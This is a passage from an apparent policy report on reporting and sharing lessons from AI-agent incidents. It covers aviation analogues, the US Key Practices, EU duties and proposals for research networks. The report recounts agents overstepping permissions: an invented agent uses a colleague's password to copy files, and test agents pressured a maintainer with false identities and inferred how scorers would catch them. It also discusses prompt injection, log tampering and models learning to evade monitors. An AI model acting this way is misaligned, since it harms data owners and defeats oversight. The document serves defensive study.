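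These figures are illustrative, and they assume that the fix always works and that somebody recognises the first incident. They are still some reason to send a lesson to whoever can apply it for everyone. Microsoft repaired EchoLeak on its own servers, so every customer got the fix without doing anything, whereas each research group has to decide for itself whether to act on a warning about passwords left in shared scripts.

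### Evidence from aviation and cybersecurity

Advocates of sharing often point to aviation. Since 1975, pilots and other aviation workers in the United States have been able to report safety problems in confidence to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system and removes identifying details from the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates the airlines, can't use the reports to punish anyone, with some exceptions. Nvidia's Justin Boitano told Axios that SAFE follows this model, with the agent's harness serving as the flight recorder.

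Wei and Heim, who studied incident reporting in nine industries, describe ASRS as the gold standard for voluntary systems. It has received over two million reports and revealed hazards that other sources missed. This shows that people use the system and that it produces useful information, but not how many accidents it has prevented. Flying has become much safer since 1975, but aircraft, training and air traffic control also improved, and no comparable national aviation system went without incident reporting to serve as a control. ASRS very probably helps, but the evidence for how much it helps is much weaker than its reputation.

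A copy of it might attract few participants, as happened with US railroads. The Confidential Close Call Reporting System also relies on NASA to receive reports, but only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. The same share of the 40 laboratories would be about one. If only that laboratory reported incidents, the others would wait an average of 20 months for the first report and have a 55% chance of receiving none within the year.

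Cybersecurity research has measured the effect of a different kind of reporting. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari of US state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the state's attorney general. The laws reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1% on average. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data even when the thief also took the key, and closing this loophole reduced complaints about data breaches by 13.1%. Wei and Heim suggest that the laws may have deterred companies from unsafe practices. If so, the study is good evidence for holding companies accountable for breaches, but it provides little evidence about whether other companies learned from the reports.

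Vulnerability disclosure comes closer to lesson sharing. A CVE entry gives a flaw a permanent name and identifies the affected software, so administrators can check whether they run it. This works well when the remedy is a new version. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said there is often "no patch to issue" when an agent uses access it should not have reached. An entry could still describe the conditions behind an incident, such as a missing file and a readable password, but administrators would have to check their own systems for them.

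Many industries also have information sharing and analysis centres, through which members warn one another about attacks. McGregor counted about 19 in the talk. Their number and survival suggest that members find them worthwhile, but it is hard to find good measurements of whether members suffer fewer or less damaging attacks. Members also tend to be organisations that already take security seriously, so a simple comparison with non-members would overstate how much the centres help.

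### Could reports help attackers?

A report that explains how a hostile text got past a filter is also useful to attackers. *Incident reporting for AI safety*, a forum post that favours incident reporting, acknowledges that sharing active security threats before a fix exists is dangerous. Researchers usually deal with this by telling the software's maintainer first and publishing after the fix, as Aim Labs did with EchoLeak.

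Waiting for a patch before publishing a flaw is less useful if attackers already know about it. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* cites a Google estimate that exploitation now begins, on average, seven days before a patch is available. In such cases, secrecy mostly keeps defenders uninformed. However, the estimate concerns conventional software flaws. If an agent failure has no patch, a rule of publishing after the repair doesn't determine when to publish.

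In the 40-laboratory model, this danger would have to be large to outweigh the benefit of sharing. With a 70-day delay and 60% adoption, if the report doubles the rate of incidents at laboratories that ignore it, the total rises from 10.4 to 13.6, which is still below the 18 without sharing. Sharing does more harm than good only if the report raises the rate at those laboratories by more than about five and a half times. That is possible for a working attack text that anyone can copy, but much less likely for a description of the permissions that let an attack succeed. A sensible exchange would therefore publish descriptions of the permissions and restrict working attack texts.

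When an agent takes an uninstructed action, there is no attacker who could learn from the incident report, but other agents may read it. OpenAI's agents inferred from the published ExploitGym paper how a scorer might catch them. Organisations may therefore need to protect details of how they monitor their agents as carefully as details of an attack.

### Liability and confidential data

McGregor expected companies and governments to build a network of incident databases around his own. Eight years later it has not formed, and in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) he blames the law more than a lack of interest. A court may order a company to produce an honest account of how its product caused harm, and a claimant's lawyer could use it against the company. This gives the companies that best understand their failures a strong reason not to write them down.

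Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026) proposes a de-identified channel so that engineers can report failures without fear of the consequences. That helps, but Wei and Heim cite evidence that people fear exposure even in anonymous systems, and anonymity makes it harder to ask follow-up questions. ASRS combines confidentiality with limits on enforcement, but SAFE gives companies that report no formal legal protection. Julien Soriano of Nvidia told Axios that there had been "very little pushback", but a company that likes the proposal in August may change its mind after a serious breach, when its lawyers are involved.

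In October 2026, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary US government guidance for incidents in which agents act without instructions. It encourages organisations to share lessons with suppliers and report near misses to the government. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes, however, that the guidance does not address legal privilege, which can keep some communications with lawyers out of court. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an informal exchange could accidentally trigger a duty to report.

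McGregor advises governments to start with security incidents, because companies already cooperate against attackers. This advice is practical and would cover poisoned packages and prompt injection. It would help less with uninstructed actions, where the company's own product caused the harm without an outside attacker. For those incidents, the liability objection is strong, at least for companies that sell agents. A university that only uses agents has less reason to fear product liability, though it may still have obligations under contracts and privacy law.

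Confidential data is an easier problem. The research agent's trajectory may contain unpublished measurements, colleagues' names and a working password, but the lesson rarely depends on them. The materials scientist could report that her agent met a missing file, found a password in a nearby script and used it, without revealing which file or whose password. In a small field, readers may still be able to guess her group from the battery material it studies, so she could leave that out too. But if she also leaves out the model, the harness and the permissions, readers cannot tell whether the warning applies to them, which is also true of most incidents in Manifold's ledger.

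### Too many reports

Near misses are valuable because they are common and nobody has been hurt. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and under 1% caused major harm. Another estimate puts near misses at up to 300 for every harmful event. The 40 laboratories have about 24 incidents a year between them, including repeats, so at that ratio they would have up to 7,200 near misses a year to report. Reading that many reports at 15 minutes each would take 1,800 hours, roughly a full-time job.

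AI makes the problem worse, because it can write reports faster than people can check them. According to the Center for Internet Security, AI-generated reports overwhelmed the vulnerability-reporting programmes of the software project cURL and the bug-bounty company HackerOne, and forced those programmes to close. The programmes attracted strangers hoping for a reward, and an exchange among known laboratories would not offer one. But an agent that drafts a report after every failed command could still flood such an exchange with reports, even if nobody meant any harm.

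ASRS has averaged more than 40,000 reports a year, so a large volume is manageable if somebody pays people to read them. One analyst could group the reports and send out a short warning when the same failure appeared at several sites, so the 40 laboratories would not each have to read 7,200 reports. A reporting threshold would reduce the work further, but it has to be clear. Wei and Heim describe how car manufacturers used vague requirements to avoid handing over documents about safety defects.

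### Do lessons transfer between different agents?

A lesson from one agent may be wrong for another. In tests by Pirch and colleagues, some attacks that failed against OpenClaw worked against IronClaw, even though both agents used the same model. An IronClaw user who had read only about OpenClaw would therefore have underestimated her risk.

A fix can still be worth sharing if it works at only some laboratories. In the 40-laboratory model, with 60% adoption and a 70-day delay, 14.2 laboratories are hit if the fix works at half of those that adopt it, compared with 10.4 if it works at all of them. The benefit is much smaller, but about four fewer laboratories are hit than without sharing. The calculation leaves out the risk that a laboratory might drop another defence because it wrongly believes the fix has solved the problem.

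Lessons about the system around a model should apply to other agents more readily than lessons about the model's behaviour. PocketOS's access token would have been just as dangerous with any other agent, whereas a sentence that led one model to use the token might have no effect on the next version. Readers can only tell the two kinds of lesson apart if an incident report describes the permissions, the harness and the model separately, rather than just stating that "our agent deleted the database".

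## What should a report on an agent incident contain, and who receives it?

A conventional vulnerability report identifies a faulty product and its affected versions. That works less well when every component does what its maker intended and the problem is the order in which an agent used them. For example, a password in a script, a careless note in an agent's memory and a missing file may each sit on a cluster for months without doing harm. They cause an incident when an agent encounters all three in one task, and no version number identifies that combination.

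Pustozerova and colleagues found no standard for reporting attacks on agents, so they collected the views of 23 experts from universities and companies and drafted a preliminary list of what a report should record. An earlier framework by Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan covers agent incidents outside security. The new list adds memory access, delegation and communication between agents, where an attack may leave traces. The list is based on expert judgement, and the paper doesn't test whether it would help investigators solve more cases.

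Poor records can also make the response to an incident more disruptive. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that conventional incident-response frameworks do not adequately handle decisions whose reasons nobody can observe. An organisation that can't tell how far an incident reaches may suspend far more than necessary. For example, if the cluster's administrators don't know which agent used a stolen password, they may have to stop every agent.

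### What an investigator needs to know

An incident report starts with the trajectory and the full context, which is all the text available to the model at each step. The harness may condense hostile text soon after it enters the context, so an administrator who saves only the final conversation can lose that text. Pustozerova and colleagues would also keep the model's reasoning text, because it can reveal an attack on the reasoning itself.

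These records can be large because the harness sends the whole prompt again with every call. If a prompt grows steadily to 100,000 tokens over 340 calls, saving every prompt in full means storing 17 million tokens, or about 68 megabytes at four characters per token. Saving only the new text takes 0.4 megabytes, but the harness must also save any condensed text that replaced earlier parts of the prompt.

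The record needs separate entries for memory reads and writes because an agent may have written a harmful note weeks before acting on it. If the agent can change its notes, the record has to include what they said at the time, since the file may have changed since then. For outside data, the record needs the source and version, or a copy if no version exists, because the owner of a web page can change it before anyone investigates.

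Pustozerova and colleagues separate the autonomy a designer intended from the autonomy the agent had during the incident. Suppose an agent writes code that makes private data public. A person may have approved the code without noticing the problem, or the user may have let the agent act continuously, so that nobody reviewed it. These cases need different remedies, but they would look identical in a report that described only the product's design.

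The list also distinguishes between the tools an agent had and the tools it used. The available tools indicate what else could have happened and which permissions an administrator might remove. The actual calls, with their arguments and responses, help an investigator tell a broken tool from a working one that a hijacked agent misused. The record should also cover effects on the operating system in terms a reader can interpret. A click's screen position, for example, is not much use unless a reader can tell that the click pressed "approve".

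The report should also record the identity used for each call, because an agent may act as its user, under its own account, or as somebody else whose password it has found. Without this, an investigator can't tell whether an administrator gave the agent too much access or the agent got around a control. Investigators can use the delegation chain to trace the request back to the person or agent that started the task.

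If several agents took part, the report should include their messages, their communication protocols, and the planned and actual sets of agents, since an orchestrator can add agents during a run. A fault can arise from how the agents interact even when each one works as designed. The order of events can also be uncertain, because the agents' clocks may disagree. If a literature agent's clock runs three seconds fast and a data agent answers its request within one second, the reply will appear in the log before the request.

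Pustozerova and colleagues leave harm, detection, remedy and the model's version out of their list because they want it to extend existing reporting schemes. A complete report also needs these four items.

### A report on an invented incident

Suppose the materials scientist is using the three-agent system from the earlier example, and all three agents share one set of notes. On 9 March, the literature agent reads a web page about a preprint and writes a note that the reference data are in a neighbouring group's folder and, falsely, that the group has agreed to share them. On 30 March, the data agent needs those data, reads the note, finds a colleague's password in a script and uses it to open the folder.

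| Element | What the university keeps | What it sends to other universities |
|---|---|---|
| Event | At 02:14 on 30 March, the data agent copied 212 files from the neighbouring group's folder | An agent used a password from a shared script to copy files without permission |
| Harm and detection | The folder's owner, named in the record, noticed a strange login at 09:40; network logs show no transfer out | A user noticed after about seven hours; no sign that data left the cluster |
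| Model and harness | Exact versions and settings | The same |
| Trajectory and context | All 340 tool calls, with prompts, outputs and reasoning | A summary in six steps |
| Memory | Full text of the note, written on 9 March and read on 30 March | A three-week-old note wrongly claimed that the owner had agreed |
| Outside data | The web page's address; the harness saved no copy, and the page has since changed | The note followed a visit to a web page that has since changed |
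| Autonomy | The design required approval for folders outside the project; the scientist switched approval off on 27 March | The user had switched off a required approval |
| Tools | File tool and shell available; both used, with all arguments and responses | The same tools, without arguments |
| Identity | The agent started under the scientist's account and then used her colleague's | The agent switched from its user's account to another person's |
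| Delegation and messages | Scientist to orchestrator to data agent, with every message | The same chain, by role |
| Cause | Unknown: the page may have contained hostile text, or the literature agent may have misread it | The same |
| Remedy | The colleague changed the password; administrators removed it from the script and deleted the note and the copies | Search shared scripts for passwords, and store the source of every note |

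The right-hand column leaves out the names, files and research topic but keeps what another administrator would need to check her own cluster. The cause remains unknown because the harness failed to save one web page.

### What to log and what to disclose

Investigators need far more evidence than readers do. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest separate versions of a report for the public, for researchers who want to reproduce the incident, and for a court. They also recommend replacing free text with fixed categories, each broad enough to include many reports. If a report lists the categories "battery research", "university cluster" and "three agents", only one group may match all three. Broader categories would protect that group, but readers would lose the sequence of events, which contains much of the lesson. The six-step summary in the example is a compromise, and somebody who knows the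 field should check it for clues to the group's identity before the university shares it.

An investigator may need the full record, including messages and names from months earlier, but EU data-protection law requires organisations to collect and keep no more personal data than they need. The EU's AI Act requires logging throughout a system's lifetime and keeping the logs for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues point out that it does not specify fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. Six months would cover the three-week-old note in the example, but it may be too short if an attacker alters an agent's memory a little at a time.

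An agent may also alter its own logs if someone has programmed or compromised it to do so. In tests, Pirch and colleagues successfully attacked logs in three of four products. Pustozerova and colleagues add that an attacker who knows the reporting scheme can design an attack that the scheme will not record. If a university records shell commands but not memory writes, for instance, the attacker can plant a false note in the agent's memory and let the agent run a normal-looking command three weeks later. Tamper-resistant storage protects existing log entries but doesn't help with events that the harness never logged.

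An attacker may also exploit compulsory reporting by causing an incident to force the victim to disclose information. A competitor could trigger a minor fault in an agent that works on a secret electrolyte, then read the recipe in the published trajectory. Publishing only totals would help, but the competitor could still infer real incidents from the totals by submitting false reports. For example, if an exchange publishes the number of incidents at battery laboratories only when it reaches five, the competitor could file four false reports. If a total of five then appears, the competitor knows that a real laboratory has reported an incident. An exchange could prevent this by verifying reporters' identities.

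Longer reports also give an insider more room to hide confidential information in ordinary-looking text. If an agent drafts or analyses reports, hostile text from the original incident may manipulate that agent too. The paper describes attacks on agent reporting systems as largely unexplored and cites no case of one. These warnings are therefore reasons to design a system carefully, but they don't show that reporting has already caused harm.

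### The American "Key Practices"

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, the voluntary US guidance on uninstructed actions by AI agents. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision, though it may also apply to those that deploy them.

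The document uses "super intelligence" (SI) where most readers would expect "AI". According to ExecutiveGov, a news site on US government business, an executive order directed agencies to make this substitution in official communications. In the document, an "SI agent" is a system with at least one generative model and software that gives it tools, which is close to the ordinary meaning of "AI agent". The term does not imply superintelligence in the usual sense of a system far more capable than any person.

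The ten practices cover five stages. The examples come from the agencies' document and from a summary by National Law Review.

| Stage | Practices | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | Restrict agents to intended communication channels; run drills |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Testing and securing the monitors | Plant decoys that reveal an agent outside its limits; allow for model outputs that attack the monitor |
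| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence; 6. Limiting and shutting down the activity | Keep rejected tool calls as well as executed ones; pause similar agents |
| Recover | 7. Verifying containment before a restart | Replay the incident to see whether the new controls catch it |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public | Warn owners of systems that the agent only passed through |

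Several of these practices address problems seen in the Hugging Face case. The agencies want people to verify key facts, with cross-checks by models from outside the family that caused the incident. METR had relied heavily on a model that took part in the attack. The agencies also recommend "training-safe recovery" when an incident happens during training, which means that recovery should neither reinforce the original behaviour nor make later misbehaviour harder to detect. If a developer only penalised a model each time a monitor caught it, the model might learn to avoid the monitor.

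The agencies define a control incident as an event in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or on human oversight. Those limits may be implicit, and the incident need not affect outsiders. A near miss is an event that posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

The agencies therefore define a near miss by whether a control failed, while hospitals and airlines usually define it by whether anybody came to harm. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes an agent in the UK AI Security Institute's tests that tried to put malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused and no harm followed, so a hospital would probably call this a near miss. Under the American definition,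 it was a control incident as soon as the agent took significant action outside its permitted task. Two organisations could report very different numbers of near misses from the same events.

A control incident also differs from a cybersecurity incident, in which the target is a computer system or its data. In a control incident, the agent causes the problem, and the target need not be a computer. The agencies mention unauthorised payments and the movement of physical equipment. If the materials scientist's agent ran a furnace outside her limits, that could be a control incident even though nobody had broken into anything.

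### Prompt injection and the victims

The definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberately planted backdoor, because the agencies treat these as instructed by an adversary. The exclusion makes sense for developers who want to study what their models do without an attacker, and ordinary cybersecurity procedures already cover attacks. But investigators often don't know the cause when they have to decide where to report. The invented incident would meet the definition if the literature agent had misread the web page, but not if hostile text on the page had caused its actions.

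A security company has made much the same objection. Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟* summarises a BleepingComputer article sponsored by BeyondTrust, which sells identity security. The article argues that the distinction is hard to apply because nobody knows an agent's intention at the time. It recommends that investigators start by asking whose credentials the agent used, because they do have an identity, a set of permissions and a log of actions. BeyondTrust benefits if organisations see incidents this way, but the advice is sound, since an administrator has to revoke a stolen password whatever the cause. A reporting form could offer "cause unknown" and let the reporter correct it later.

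The agencies advise operators to set up channels through which outsiders can report an incident, to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, and to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders. A co-founder of Mitiga, another security vendor, argued in TechRadar that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. All of this advice depends on the operator noticing what its agent did. Hugging Face had to respond without knowing whose agents had broken in, and Services Australia waited 83 days for a notice. The practices are mainly for operators, so a victim in that position still needs separate advice on what to look for in its own logs.

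Notifying victims matters most when only they can stop the damage. Lebanon24 reports that OpenCode, a coding tool, told some users of its hosted service that their access keys for outside AI providers had leaked. The article puts the share of affected users at 1.4%, and users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in one night. Only the account holder could cancel a key, through the provider that had issued it, so a user who didn't know about the leak could not stop the charges.

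The practices are not legally binding, but National Law Review predicts that they will become a benchmark for judging whether an organisation acted reasonably. After an accident, a university that deploys agents could therefore be asked whether it followed the practices, even though the agencies wrote them mainly for frontier developers.

### What NIST plans next

More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop on AI incidents on 14 May 2026. The workshop followed from the White House's 2025 AI Action Plan. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) quotes the plan's aim of limiting damage to critical services when AI systems fail. NIST announced the resulting report, Internal Report 8621, in a bulletin sent on 2 November, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026).

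According to ExecutiveGov, participants thought that ordinary security monitoring could miss prompt injection and unauthorised agent actions. They also doubted that disconnecting one computer would contain an agent with access to several connected services. They proposed that an administrator contain the agent by revoking its permissions everywhere at once. In the invented incident, disconnecting the data agent's node would have left the colleague's password usable from every other node.

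A university can log its own network, but the model provider may hold much of the evidence, including records of what the model received and produced. Participants therefore wanted contracts to include audit rights, incident notices and commitments to preserve evidence. A large university system could negotiate such terms more easily than a single research group paying by credit card.

MeriTalk, which covers technology in the US government, reports that NIST plans a community of interest where organisations can exchange lessons, hold exercises and help shape future guidance. NIST would also revise its main incident-response guide, SP 800-61. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI, and a possible Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. This could give universities official advice on both kinds of incident, but investigators who don't know the cause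 would need to use the two parts together. NIST has set no deadlines for this work.

### Duties in the European Union

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. Pustozerova and colleagues give its starting date as 2 August 2026. A later package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for the products covered by Annex I. Article 73 therefore took effect before the main requirements for the systems it covers.

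Article 73 requires a report only when an incident leads to a harm that the Act defines as serious. If an attacker took control of an agent through a flaw such as EchoLeak but caused no such harm, the article would not require a report. This is a significant obstacle to learning from incidents, because other users would benefit from a warning before anybody is hurt.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have a separate duty under Article 55 to report incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Commitment 9 of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice explains how they can meet it. Pustozerova and colleagues consider the code the most detailed EU instrument on incident reporting. According to the code, nobody can fully reconstruct an incident afterwards, so developers have to decide in advance what to record. A provider that builds an AI system on its own general-purpose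 model also sends its Article 73 reports to the AI Office instead of a national authority.

European aviation law, like ASRS in the United States, removes identifying details and avoids punishing the people who report, but it covers compulsory as well as voluntary reports. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for Article 73. They contrast it with the Biological Weapons Convention, where worries about exposing intellectual property have led to under-reporting.

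### Which channel fits a university laboratory?

The Frontier Model Forum uses "incident reporting" to mean a formal notice to a government body, and "information sharing" to mean a continuing exchange in several directions that helps everyone learn. Several of the channels below combine the two.

| Channel | Who reports | What it covers | Compulsory? | Confidential or public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
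| CISA's form | Any organisation | Cyber incidents | For US federal civilian agencies; voluntary for most others | Goes to CISA, which may use it to warn others |
| NIST and NSA centres | Developers, evaluators and deployers of highly capable agents | Control incidents and near misses | No | Goes to the two agencies |
| Notice to affected parties | The agent's operator | Systems that the agent compromised or exploited | Not under the Key Practices; other law or a contract may require it | Goes to the systems' owners |
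| Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems in the EU | Serious incidents, as defined by harm | Yes | Goes to national authorities or the AI Office |
| Commitment 9 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | The legal duty is; signing the code is not | Goes to the AI Office |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | Not by law | Private |
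| SAFE, as proposed | Members | Agent incidents | Not by law | Confidential at first, with some facts public within 30 days |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Harm from AI of any kind | No | Public after review by editors |

If the invented incident happened at an American university, the university should tell the neighbouring group first, because the group has to check its files and its member has to change the password. The university could then use CISA's form. Help Net Security's *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked* (2026) reports that the agency estimates a response takes 30 minutes, does not require an account, and asks for personal information only when needed to understand the incident. The form asks about malware, attempts to trick people, hacking techniques and insider threats. An agent that used a colleague's password might count as hacking or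 as an insider threat, and if universities classify such incidents differently, CISA will find it harder to connect their reports.

A stricter American rule is pending that would generally give organisations covered by a 2022 law on critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident and 24 hours to report a ransom payment, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). The final rule was still under White House review on 11 November, so universities could not yet know whether it would cover them. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* mentions a Senate bill that would set the same 72-hour limit for the Pentagon's large AI suppliers.

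The university could also send a voluntary report to the NIST and NSA centres. National Law Review notes that such reports should focus on the unsanctioned action and why it happened, not just on which system the agent compromised. The cause is unknown in this case, but the harness versions, the switched-off approval and the false note might still help a developer. At a European university, the scientist would normally be a user of the agent, not its provider. Copying 212 files would also be unlikely to count as a serious incident under Article 73. If the files contained personal data, data-protection law might require a separate notice.

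None of these channels is designed to get the lesson to administrators of other research clusters. CISA might warn them after several similar reports, but it is unlikely to issue a national alert over a single report about a password in a script. The AI Incident Database is open to everyone, but an administrator would have to search for the case among thousands of reports on other subjects. The frontier developers in the Frontier Model Forum warn each other directly, but using their models doesn't qualify a university to join.

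## How could research communities pool lessons and practice?

A warning about passwords in shared scripts should reach the administrators of other clusters, but other groups need to learn from it too. Running an agent safely in research requires knowledge spread across four groups.

| Group | What its members tend to know | What they may not know |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning researchers | How training and prompts shape a model's behaviour, and how to measure it | How a working cluster is connected, and what an intruder would try there |
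| Security researchers | How attackers combine small flaws, and how to contain an intrusion | Why a model keeps going when a task is impossible |
| Scientists who use agents | Which data a task needs, which files nobody can replace, and when a result looks wrong | What permissions the agent has inherited |
| Operators of research infrastructure | Which services can reach one another, and what normal use looks like | What the scientist asked for, and what the agent read |

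OpenAI's tests in the summer of 2026 had a gap of this kind within one company. When agents took control of the package store in early July, the incident responders treated it as an ordinary intrusion. The research model's developers knew they had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. If the responders had known this too, they would have had good reason to expect the agents to look for another way out, and good reason to change the task or stop the tests.

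In Palo Alto Networks' *Securing AI Agents*, a co-author of one of the proposals discussed below writes that AI researchers and security professionals have often worked separately, with different assumptions about risk. The post also promotes security products for agents, which the company sells, but the OpenAI case supports the point.

### Networks that already exist

Research institutions already have organisations that pass on security warnings, such as REN-ISAC, the information sharing and analysis centre for research and higher education. Its *Creating AI policies for your campus with Maggie Abate* (2025) advises security offices to build a community of practice with researchers and IT staff. It also recommends tabletop exercises (talking through an invented incident) on prompt injection and compromised model supply chains. A cluster's staff could run one on the uploaded-folder example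 to find out whether anyone knows how to stop the agent.

REN-ISAC has also published a post on AI browsers and extensions, and announced that research and education partners around the world had renewed an agreement to share information about cyber threats. Partners could use such an agreement to warn each other across borders about a poisoned package. It may be less useful for sharing reports of actions that agents take without being instructed to, since these involve no attacker. REN-ISAC closes some of its exchanges to outsiders, including its member meeting, so its public posts are a poor guide to what its members have heard about agents.

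Trusted CI, the cybersecurity centre of the US National Science Foundation (NSF), has a project on this subject called Secure Use of AI. Diaz-Gonzalez (2026) announced it in February in *Trusted CI News and Notes*, explaining that research lacked standardised guidance on the security implications of AI tools. By the end of April, the project had published a review of existing AI frameworks. It was also looking for scientists, infrastructure staff and project leaders to interview (Diaz-Gonzalez, 2026, in *Trusted CI Newsletter*), which would bring in at least two of the four groups. It was still working out what its guidance should cover.

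The most detailed advice for scientists comes from the US Department of Energy. Its Genesis Mission, a programme to apply AI to science, began with an executive order in November 2025 and involves all 17 of the department's national laboratories, according to the department's *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026). One team is building a common framework for running thousands of models, agents and tool calls at once. That team must also spread good practice for agents, according to the department's *ModCon Townhall* (2026). The department's *AI Security and Safety*, a web page for Genesis teams, lists twelve minimum rules, a six-step response to incidents and nine questions to answer before connecting an agent to data or tools. One of the questions is Willison's test for data theft. Teams are to report incidents to their own institution, and the page doesn't describe a way to pass the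 lesson to another laboratory.

Particle physicists share the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid, which links computing centres in many countries to process data from CERN's accelerator. Its security teams are used to tracing one stolen login across several sites, a skill investigators would need if an agent used a scientist's key to move jobs to another centre. CERN's column on agents, mentioned earlier, is advice for the laboratory's own staff, so it doesn't show what the grid's security teams have told other sites. It is also unclear what the national research networks, which connect universities to one another, have issued on agents. Their security teams would be well placed to spot the same unusual traffic at several universities, but they can't see what an agent read.

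Other organizations are taking up the subject late or for different audiences. EDUCAUSE, an association for technology in higher education, has scheduled an online symposium, *Agents Everywhere*, for January 2027. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners wrote their joint guidance for government, critical infrastructure and industry, so a university has to work out for itself how the advice applies to a shared cluster.

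### Three proposals

Three proposals from 2025 and 2026 would add to these networks. They differ mainly in who should act first.

The Computing Research Association, which has more than 270 member organisations in North America, answered a request for evidence from NIST. *CRA and CCC’s Response to the Notice of Request for Information* (Greenstadt, Taufer and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing security models don't suit autonomous agents. It is unclear how a person should delegate credentials to an agent, and the risk depends on who is using the agent and for what. The response also claims that there is no way to audit an agent's actions. That goes too far, because a harness and an operating system can both record actions, although the records may not show why the agent took them.

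Greenstadt and colleagues want NIST to turn "human in the loop" into testable practices. Guidance for coding agents would name the people accountable, say when they must review AI-written code, require records of what the agent changed, and define adequate human oversight. They also want stronger connections between researchers and security practitioners in industry, so that researchers learn how professionals handle real problems. Scientists who only use agents would need such connections too, but their response focuses on computing research.

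*Assessing Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence* (Mackoul, 2026) summarised the response for the computing research community in April. NIST has since analysed the evidence it received and helped write the Key Practices. Those practices mainly concern actions that highly capable agents take without being instructed to, so they don't replace the guidance on coding agents that the association requested.

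The second proposal is for researchers and companies to build a standard testing environment together, a realistic sandbox that any developer could use or reproduce. *Achieving a Secure AI Agent Ecosystem* (Nichols, Nevo and Greaves, 2025) reports on a workshop where participants repeatedly asked for one. The workshop was convened by the research funder Schmidt Sciences, the policy institute RAND and Palo Alto Networks. Participants reasoned that an agent's security depends on its surroundings as well as its model, so two teams that test in different surroundings can't compare their results. The wide range of measured success rates for attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 illustrates the problem.

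Nichols and colleagues mention environments that include a company network, a phone, a car and an electricity grid, but not a research cluster. A version for science would need a scheduler, shared project folders, logins from several institutions and perhaps a simulated instrument. NSF already funds SPHERE, a facility for reproducible security experiments, which in February was moving from construction to regular operation. SPHERE might be a sensible place to start, though Diaz-Gonzalez does not mention testing agents there.

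Developers may tune their agents to a standard environment, making its scores a weaker measure of how the agents handle unfamiliar attacks. To limit this, the environment's operators would have to keep some tests secret and replace them regularly.

The workshop report also calls for an independent global consortium that would give new agents standard identifiers, classify malicious behaviour and share information about real attacks. It argues that organisations have little incentive to report attacks on AI, and that defences rarely get funding until real attacks increase. SAFE, the industry exchange proposed 14 months later, has a similar purpose, but this doesn't show that the workshop led to it. The report had no formal peer review. The workshop also did not rank its many recommendations, so funders can't tell from the report which to fund first.

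The third proposal, *Securing Agentic AI* (2025), divides the work among everyone involved. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore wrote this discussion paper with FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. It notes that one company may train the model, another supply the tools for building agents, and a third choose the data and permissions, so none of them can guarantee the security of the whole. The paper therefore lists duties for twelve kinds of participant and calls for reproducible evaluations, shared attack benchmarks and new logging standards. It also suggests that industry and academia could jointly develop standard plans for containing and recovering from failures.

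Academic researchers appear in that list as people who study agents, for example by looking for collusion between them. But a university also buys agents, builds them and employs the people who use them, so it would have the duties of at least four participants. Dividing responsibility this way is useful when each duty has an owner, but in a small research group one doctoral student might be responsible for all of them.

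The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore has since finalised its security guidance for agents. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore CSA's Addendum on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) reports that the agency released the voluntary guidance on 17 June 2026. The agency had opened its consultation on the guidance two days before it published the discussion paper, so the guidance was not simply a result of that paper. The worked examples include client onboarding, fraud detection and coding assistants, and a computing centre could adapt the coding assistant example.

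The three proposals are compatible. NIST could define what a test must measure, researchers could build the test environment, and a division of duties could settle who runs the test before an agent goes into use. But none of the proposals was written mainly for scientists who run agents on shared machines, so a research community would have to fill in many of the details.

### What to share besides incident reports

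Communities can share something useful before an accident happens. For example, a computing centre that has worked out how to confine a coding agent without breaking the scheduler can publish its configuration. Other centres would still need to check this working example against their own systems, but that is easier than starting from a list of principles.

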